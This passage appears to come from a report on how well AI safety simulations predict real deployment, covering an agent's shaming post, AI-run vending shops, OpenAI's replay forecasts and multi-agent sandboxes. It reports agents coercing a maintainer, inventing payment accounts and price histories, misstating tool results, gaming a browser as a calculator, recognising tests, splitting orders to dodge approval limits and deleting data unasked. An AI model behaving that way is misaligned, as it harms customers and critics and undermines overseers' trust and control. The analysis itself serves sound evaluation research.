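It is uncertain how far the agent acted alone. It published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity, which suggests that no human was operating it. Its anonymous operator later came forward, denied having ordered or reviewed the post, and said that the usual instruction was for the agent to respond to comments itself, but this account cannot be verified. Shambaugh, whom the post attacked, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without direction, a 20% chance that the operator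 directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

If the explanation Shambaugh considers most likely is right, the incident shows that an agent in real use has tried to coerce someone without being instructed to, which no simulation could have shown. Although it involved public shaming rather than blackmail, the incident also had the four steps that nostalgebraist found missing: a maintainer rejected some code, the agent received the rejection, it responded with an attack, and a real person had to defend his reputation.

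The agent's personality file is also relevant to the argument about system prompts. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. But someone did write, or let the agent write, ordinary-looking instructions that may have encouraged aggression.

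One incident cannot show how often such attacks happen. Nobody knows how many agents had received similar rejections by then, or how many other attacks went unnoticed because the victim had no audience. This case became known because it was dramatic and its target wrote about it, which is also a form of selection. The incident does not validate the 96% figure for Claude Opus 4 either, because that figure concerned a different act, model and set of instructions.

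The Shambaugh incident could still be the basis for a better simulation. Lynch and colleagues wrote a scenario inspired by it, but in theirs the operator tells the agent to shut down, so the results can't be compared with the real incident. A closer reconstruction would keep the rejected code and the personality file, then change one line of the file at a time. The researchers would have to try several models, because the operator had switched between providers and the public record does not show which model wrote the post. If attacks were common with the file and rare without it, that would be good evidence that the file mattered, but a single real attack would be consistent with almost any rate the simulation produced.

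## An AI-run shop, simulated and real

It is fairly easy to let an AI agent run a real shop, so researchers can check a simulated shop against a real one, which they can't do with simulated blackmail. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, built a simulated vending business in early 2025 and then helped Anthropic open a real one. Some of the agents' failures occurred in both, and others could only have occurred in the real shop.

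### The simulated machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The model searches the web for wholesalers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. A second AI agent does the physical work, such as filling the machine and collecting the cash. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the model's final net worth, counted as its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

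GPT-4o plays the wholesalers, using facts about real companies. A formula simulates the customers' purchases. GPT-4o assigns each product a usual level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. With an elasticity of −1.5, for example, charging 20% above the reference price would cut sales by about 30%. The program then adjusts sales for the weather, the date and the variety of products, and adds random noise. Backlund and Petersson report no comparison between the simulated sales and real ones.

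Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, o3-mini with $907, and GPT-4o with $335, less than it started with. One person, who had five hours and no prior knowledge of the task, finished with $844.

The person's run covered only 67 simulated days, so profit per day is a fairer comparison. The person made about $5.10 a day. o3-mini ranks above the person but made at most $4.70 a day, since its sales continued for 86 days on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made more per day than the person. At the person's rate, earning Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average profit would have taken 335 days, far longer than its runs lasted.

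Some of Sonnet's runs were much worse than its average, including one in which it sold nothing. On the morning of a delivery date, models often assumed that the order had already arrived, when it was due later that day. They then tried to stock the machine, received error messages and drew the wrong conclusion. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

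### The shop in the office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs staff restocked it, and customers could message Claudius on Slack, the company's chat system.

The shop lost money. Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. Claudius sold other metal cubes for less than they cost, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

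On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It later said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it was an AI, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fool's Day and inventing a meeting in which security had explained its behavior as a joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

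### Failures in both, and failures only in the real shop

Backlund and Petersson tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulation, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the real shop, with different tools and instructions. The difference between the simulated profit and the real loss therefore doesn't measure how optimistic the simulator was, but the kinds of failure can still be compared.

Agents acted on false beliefs, with growing alarm, in both the simulated and the real shops. The real emails to Anthropic's security team resemble the simulated emails to the FBI. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven real machines and six models, contains a closer match. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote pages about a "nuclear payment" apocalypse when staff were slow to handle refunds. In the simulator, Claude 3.5 Haiku had threatened a supplier with "total nuclear legal intervention".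 Backlund and Petersson published their examples before the real cases occurred, so nobody could have designed the simulator to match them.

The agents gave in to customers only in the real shops, because the simulator used a formula for customers and nobody could ask for a discount. None of the agents on the seven real machines made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly intervened. One agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. A customer who copied an employee's Slack profile persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but a human had to approve purchases and no order went through. Anthropic and Andon Labs both suspect that the models gave in so easily because they were trained to be helpful. If so, a simulator with customers who could bargain would have exposed the weakness.

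The formula also left out competition. In the office, Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where staff could get it for free.

The office was also an unusual setting for a shop, because many of the customers worked in AI and enjoyed tricking the agent. Andon Labs concedes that this makes its tests less realistic. In phase one, Andon Labs also secretly played the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool could not send real emails. Phase one therefore tested how the agent handled real customers, but its test of how the agent handled suppliers was only partly real.

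### Why the shop began to make money

The report on phase two, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much better business. Weeks with a loss became uncommon, and the shop expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic had changed many things:

- Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- Claudius received a customer database, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost.
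- New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them.
- A second agent acted as chief executive, and a third designed merchandise.

Meanwhile, the staff grew tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic considers the new procedures among the most effective changes. This is plausible, but no experiment separated their effect from the effects of the newer models or the staff's waning persistence.

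The chief executive agent probably didn't help much. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, and two safeguards built on one model might share weaknesses in the same way.

Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them a 1958 law forbids such contracts. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* took over a machine with an AI shopkeeper and an AI chief executive, the agents bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish and ran the business into financial ruin, according to Futurism. This suggests that the profits in Anthropic's offices depended partly on who the customers were.

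### A harder simulator

Andon Labs used its experience with real machines to build a new version of the simulator. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the main additions: suppliers who try to cheat the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The list doesn't include customers who haggle over prices. Each run now lasts a simulated year, and the score is the final bank balance.

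These scores come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and from a September post, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). They are averages of five or six runs:

| Final balance | Model |
|---|---|
| $15,515 | GPT-6 Astra |
| $14,428 | GPT-6 Sol |
| $11,182 | Claude Opus 5 |
| $10,937 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| $10,537 | Grok 4.7 |
| $9,619 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| $9,235 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

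Small differences in score mean little. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, but the leaderboard gives margins of $2,094 and $1,181 for their scores. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best score, but that figure does not come from a person actually playing.

A low score may not mean that a model is bad at business. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article about a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November. The model recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated bankrupt suppliers as traps and complaints as exam questions, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicion may have cost it money, although nobody has tested this by removing the clues that it was in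 a test.

Suspicion can also affect how a model treats people. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) described a run in which an earlier Fable model considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. It is unclear how the same model would treat a real customer.

The same problem affects the deception that Andon Labs found in September. Opus 5.5 invented price histories when bargaining with suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. On the real machines in 2025, almost all the deception that Andon Labs found was a model inventing something to please a customer. Those models were older, so the difference could come from the models or from the setting.

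Customer demand is easier to validate. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of 20 vending machines from a real company's sales records. They tested its demand model by fitting it to earlier records and predicting sales for eight later weeks on 67 machines. Predicted total sales were within 0.7% of the actual total. For a single machine in a single week, the errors averaged 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated the machine's recent average. The total was much more accurate because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

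However, this test held prices at their reference level. Shi and colleagues chose the price elasticities themselves, between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the type of site, and say that the response to prices remains unvalidated. At 2.4, a 10% price cut makes a product about 29% more attractive to customers, and at 3.5 about 45%. Only one of the five models they tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, earned more than a simple program with fixed rules for ordering and pricing. Since profits depend heavily on prices, this result could change with different elasticities.

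### Lights that passed in simulation

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, made a much stricter comparison between simulation and reality, using smart homes instead of shops. They gave the same commands to a simulator and to real devices, and judged both by the same criteria. A camera checked whether a real lamp was on or off, but only after it had proved able to tell the difference under that day's lighting. If it could not, Zhan and colleagues left the trial out of the failure rate and reported it separately. They wanted to know the false clearance risk:

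P(failure in the home | pass in the simulator)

In the main tests, the simulator passed all 240 trials with lights. The number that failed in the home depended on what counted as success:

| What had to be correct in the home | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| The result when the system reported the command complete | 240 |
| The status shown by the software after a set delay | 20 |
| The light seen by the camera after a set delay | 42 |
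| The final state, once the light had settled | 0 |

In all 42 failures that the camera recorded, a lamp was still lit a quarter of a second or less after a command to turn it off. The 17.5% failure rate therefore depends on the delays that Zhan and colleagues chose to test. Longer delays would have lowered it, so it isn't the rate at which smart homes fail.

These failures did not appear in the simulator because it did not represent the time a real lamp takes to respond. Software can also report a device's state wrongly. When someone switched on a television by hand, its reported status was still out of date about 160 seconds later. A door sensor recorded 85 changes instead of 40 when a door opened and closed 20 times. An agent that relies on such reports might act on false information, like the simulated shopkeepers who thought their stock had arrived.

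A second simulator did not help, because it gave the same result as the first on every case that both could evaluate and so missed the same failures. At two other sites, the software's reports and the final states were always correct, because the devices confirmed each change before the software updated its status. The cameras at those sites could not check what happened within the first second.

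Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict which passes would fail. They recorded how often each kind of check had failed in earlier trials, then predicted the results for a door sensor that switches on a lamp, a combination they had not yet measured on real devices. The passes in this test came from the home's real software with virtual devices, not from the simulator. In all 11 sessions, their predictions beat those of a method that ignored the kind of check. But a simple record of each device's past timings did better than both in seven of the last eight sessions, which were held under controlled lighting. Timing the actual devices may be enough in a home where conditions are stable.

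### Copying a real shop

A shop is harder to pair with a simulation than a lamp, because its customers and stock change every day. A chatbot's developer can score forecasts against a very large number of real conversations, but a shop has only one history to score them against. Andon Labs now copies a real business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has done so far, and runs the copy forward in simulation. Petersson reports that models in these copies are much less likely to suspect they are in a simulation, at least for the first few turns.

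One copy came from an AI-run radio station, where a Gemini model had played a song strongly associated with Nazi marches after a listener asked for it. Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. With only 25 runs each, the true rate for those last two models could still be as high as roughly 11%. All these figures concern a single request, but no rate could be estimated from the original incident alone.

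Nobody has yet shown that the copies continue as the real businesses do. Andon Labs could check this by running a copy alongside its original for a week and comparing their sales, discounts and refunds.

There is also very little evidence on whether the simulator ranks models correctly. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm lost money under Gemini 3.1 Pro and seemed to do better under GPT-5.5. This matches the simulated leaderboard at the time, where GPT-5.5 was third with no Gemini model above it. But a comparison of two models would match half the time by chance, and Gemini ran the café during its opening publicity, before GPT-5.5 took over. A fairer test would rotate five models through the same real machines, with the same tools as in the simulator. If the simulator's scores were unrelated to real profits, the two rankings would have only a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly.

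## Replaying real conversations to forecast a model's behaviour after release

A chatbot developer can forecast how often a new model will misbehave, then check the forecast by counting misbehaviour after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They replayed real ChatGPT conversations with a new model and used the rate of misbehaviour in the replay as the forecast.

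Unlike the blackmail and sabotage scenarios, a random sample of real conversations shows roughly how often each situation arises.

### The five steps

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment built to resemble the real product.
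3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the instructions for the graders, which are language models that label each reply. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

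Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn from four releases of OpenAI's "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing web search results.

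They compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which covers nine of the categories and consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and hypotheses on 6 March 2026, before the release. It registered new forecasts, which are the main ones, on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic. By then the public had been using GPT-5.4 for about six weeks, but nobody on the team looked at the measured rates until the next day. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the main forecasts preregistered without mentioning the update.

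### Measuring the error

If r₁ is the forecast rate and r₂ the measured one, the error is

max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

The team forecast that 25.1 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 would contain hateful content, and later measured 39.0. The forecast divided by the measured rate is 0.64, and the measured rate divided by the forecast is 1.55. The error is the larger of the two. A forecast of 60.6 would have been too high by the same factor. A rate of zero would make one ratio infinite, so the team adds half a case to every count, which turns zero cases in 100,000 replies into a rate of 0.5 per 100,000.

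There were 60 forecasts, one for each category in each of three releases. OpenAI gives their median error as 1.5, and Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the forecast and measured rates on a logarithmic scale. These figures are less impressive than they seem, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the measured rates ran from 2 to 322 per 100,000. The published rates for that release give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that just reuses GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

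### Forecasting the direction of change

A developer may care most about whether a problem will become more or less common. To forecast this, Williams and colleagues compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that any bias the two shared would cancel out. Among categories whose measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases that both methods covered, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

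Three of the older test's six failures concerned extremist content. Every model had passed all of the test's extremism prompts, so it could not forecast a change in either direction. That is a real flaw, so it's fair to count those failures, but the 92% and 54% overstate the simulation's advantage where the older test still works. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the older test scores 7.

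Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blinded forecasts. The simulation was right in all four and the older test in two. (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a forum post with the same title as the paper, wrongly presents the 92% and 54% as results of the GPT-5.4 study.)

### Losing to "no change"

The preregistered tests used a different score, the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were correct. This score gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones. Williams and colleagues forecast 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies and measured 322. For extremist content, they forecast 1.3 and measured 4.6. The 2.5-fold error for fabricated facts adds about 40 times as much to the score as the 3.5-fold error for extremist content.

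By this score, the simulation did better than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories and on average (p = 0.047). The p-values changed along the way:

| GPT-5.4 forecasts | Against "no change" | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
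| Updated after release, with outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting two errors in the comparison figures | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before the release did not significantly outperform either alternative. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors, one of which was a figure of 74 for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts that should have been 267.7. The team says nobody should treat the final 0.047 as a confirmed result.

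Challenging Prompts is also a fairly weak baseline for the simulation to beat. Scores on deliberately difficult prompts aren't rates of behaviour in ordinary use, so the team converted them by fitting a line for each category to data from the three earlier models. Three points are too few to estimate a line's two parameters well. Nearly all of the simulation's net advantage comes from three categories, and in two of them GPT-5.4 had passed every prompt in the older test.

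Some of the individual forecasts were very good and others very bad (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
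| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast also predicted a decrease, but the behaviour became three times as common.

Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. Part of this difference is to be expected, because the error of a forecast of no change grows with the size of the change. A developer deciding whether to release a model has only the forecasts and doesn't know which categories will change. Going by the published figures, eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate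 by a factor of at least 1.5, and the rate then moved in the forecast direction in five of them.

It is therefore safer to compare one simulation with another, as the team did to forecast whether rates would rise or fall, than to compare a simulation with a measured rate. OpenAI has since adopted this approach. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. It forecasts, for example, that disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

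### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running a further simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4. For each category,

forecast ÷ measured rate = (forecast ÷ further simulation) × (further simulation ÷ measured rate)

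The forecast and the further simulation use the same model and environment, so the first ratio reflects only the change in conversations. The second ratio compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it reflects the environment. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below it, the errors partly cancel.

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that runs ChatGPT, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. It makes sense that this affected the calculator hacking forecast most, since calculator hacking depends on how the browser tool behaves.

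Removing personal details can also make a replay unfaithful. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the simulation showed a rise in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that its de-identification software was causing false positives. OpenAI calls the whole method "still experimental" and says the estimates sometimes have significant biases.

OpenAI considers it good news that the environment causes the largest errors, because engineers can improve the environment more easily than they can predict how people's conversations will change. They can also measure this error before a release by replaying the current model's conversations through that same model. The GPT-5.6 card reports that when OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The errors for disallowed content were mostly consistent with chance, but several of those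 for misaligned behaviour were not.

The small effect of changing conversations is less reassuring because the four models were close relatives, released within about seven months, and people presumably used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Even while a single model was in use, many rates varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, though updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this. The team sampled conversations from long periods and now thinks the most recent ones would have been a better choice.

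### Simulating the tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single task, reading files, running programs and contacting other services. When researchers replay such a task with an unreleased model, they have a second language model make up the response to each call, because on live systems the unreleased model might do the damage they are trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4 and replayed them with GPT-5.5. They gave the tool simulator four aids: the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. With perfect realism, it would choose the simulated one 50% of the time.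 It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four.

The 49.5% partly reflects tuning, since the team improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds. Later versions, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, scored 42% and 42.6%. A judge might also miss differences that affect behaviour, so comparing rates of misbehaviour is more informative. OpenAI says that when the team replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones.

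This kind of simulation also correctly predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then found increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use, according to the GPT-5.6 card. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was an easier test than forecasting from an older model's tasks alone.

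### How rare a behaviour can be

The team's third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of its replies. The team calculated this threshold for the audit of real conversations after release, assuming that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. In a sample of 700,000, a behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% should appear about 20 times, and the chance that it appears fewer than ten times is 0.5%. With ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

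The audit found nothing new, which supports the hypothesis if the assumptions are right. However, there is little evidence that the audit catches the behaviours it should. Williams and colleagues showed retrospectively that auditing simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. They showed this for only one behaviour, which was fairly common.

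If a popular service produced 100 million replies a day, a behaviour just below the 0.003% threshold would still occur nearly 3,000 times a day. OpenAI gives one in 200,000 messages as the lower limit for measuring behaviours already on the list. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

How much this matters depends on the harm. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomes the shift towards measuring ordinary use, and isn't much worried that people can trick a model into making hateful statements if it rarely makes them in practice. Help with a biological weapon is different, because a single case might be a disaster. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to adversarial testing.

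Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting the rates for the uneven sampling. This could reveal rarer failures, but only if something in the old conversations can trigger them.

### Whether the models recognise the replay

The replay was also meant to give models fewer clues that someone is testing them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen in 0.12% of real conversations, a similar share of simulated ones, and 62% to 76% of transcripts from conventional alignment tests.

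These results are for ordinary chats, and for GPT-5.2 continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. A new model instead continues conversations that an older model began, and in coding tasks parts of its environment are simulated too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's simulated coding tasks and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but in 0.76% of the original tasks, which various models had carried out. Astra may show more test awareness than those models even in real use. For this reason, OpenAI puts more weight on the judge's difficulty in telling real continuations from simulated ones. It also found that reasoning about oversight was almost equally common in simulated and real use. Measuring Astra's test awareness in its own real coding tasks would be a more direct check.

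A commenter on the forum post says that models often suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and that this also happens in real use. Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. A simulator whose tools work too smoothly could therefore reduce both suspicion and misbehaviour, in which case a low rate of test awareness would be a misleading sign of realism.

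### Graders that are themselves models

An accurate forecast doesn't show that the graders are accurate. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts in both the replay and real use, the two measured rates can still match perfectly. A match shows that the simulation predicts the graders' results in real use, but checking whether those results are right requires a separate comparison with human judgement.

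OpenAI published such a check for the monitor it uses on coding tasks. According to the GPT-5.5 card, the monitor's ratings matched the staff labels 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as serious. OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to test how it would handle a new kind. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4, but fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so they might never have seen a new and serious kind of misbehaviour.

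The graders also rely on reading the model's reasoning, which is becoming less revealing. In a replay of 54,218 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the Astra card reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour, which could explain some of the gap. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning, but subtle deception is harder to catch that way.

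### Conversations outside the sample

The forecasts cover only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from outside developers' software. People may well choose a Temporary Chat for their most sensitive questions, so some harms could occur at quite different rates there.

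The method also simulates only one reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but describe those experiments as preliminary. The older model wrote all the earlier replies, so the replay can't capture effects that the new model would have gradually over a conversation. Emotional reliance might be one such effect, since it plausibly builds up over many exchanges. Its measured rate was three times the forecast, though differences between the simulated and real environments could also have caused that error.

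The GPT-5.4 study is evidence only about chats like those in its sample, with models much like their predecessors. If a new model can do something that no earlier one could, people will start conversations that the old data don't contain.

Scoring forecasts after every release would show how quickly accuracy declines as models and their uses change. So far OpenAI has done this less consistently than its method requires. The safety and alignment sections of the Astra card include a simulation of coding tasks inside OpenAI, but none of ChatGPT conversations. The GPT-5.6 card says that nobody could fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation software had changed too much. Keeping a frozen copy of the old software would be a simple way to avoid this problem.

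### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't sample OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

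Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the study to five models and called the forecasts "surprisingly accurate", but 95% of the forecasts fell within a range that allowed them to be up to about 11 times too high or too low. With errors that large, one can use the forecasts to distinguish very common failures from very rare ones, but not to tell whether a new model is twice as bad as the last one.

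The forecasts were much worse for the six categories most connected with agents and tools, such as claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so they must have calculated the two figures differently. The poor forecasts are unsurprising, because two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

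Outside researchers also can't see most models' full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A grader can more easily judge whether a model is hiding doubts if it can check the reasoning for them.

OpenAI employees ran this work on OpenAI's models and checked it against OpenAI's data, so it was not an independent replication. But Sheahan and Carroll also tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating scenarios that test for serious misbehaviour. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. One explanation is that a model's behaviour in ordinary chats is related to its behaviour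 when the stakes are high. Another, which Sheahan and Carroll call more cautious, is that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

Neither ranking shows how often the other companies' models misbehave in real use. WildChat consists of conversations with older ChatGPT models, so it may predict OpenAI's rates better than the other companies'. Only those companies have the conversations needed to measure their own models' rates.

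## Sandboxes in which many AI agents interact

Companies want agents that deal with other agents, such as a shopper's agent that bargains with a seller's. A replayed conversation only tests how one model answers one user, so researchers study these interactions by placing several agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can act without reaching outside systems.

The main reason for testing agents together is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", as Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute put it. In one of their invented examples, a retailer tells one agent to keep products in stock and another to avoid tying up cash in stock. The stock agent orders more, and the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks every order "critical". The cash agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, so the stock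 agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and still runs out of some products. Testing either agent alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because it arises from how the agents respond to each other.

### A market of buying and selling agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulates a market in which language models act for every customer and every business. A customer's agent might look for a Mexican restaurant with crispy flautas, outdoor seating and live music. It can search, send messages and pay, while the restaurants' agents answer questions and propose prices. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A purchase has value only if it includes everything the customer asked for, and the customer's agent is told to get all of it at the lowest price. The team ran each experiment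 five times.

When each agent received the three best matches for its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% for GPT-4o and by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

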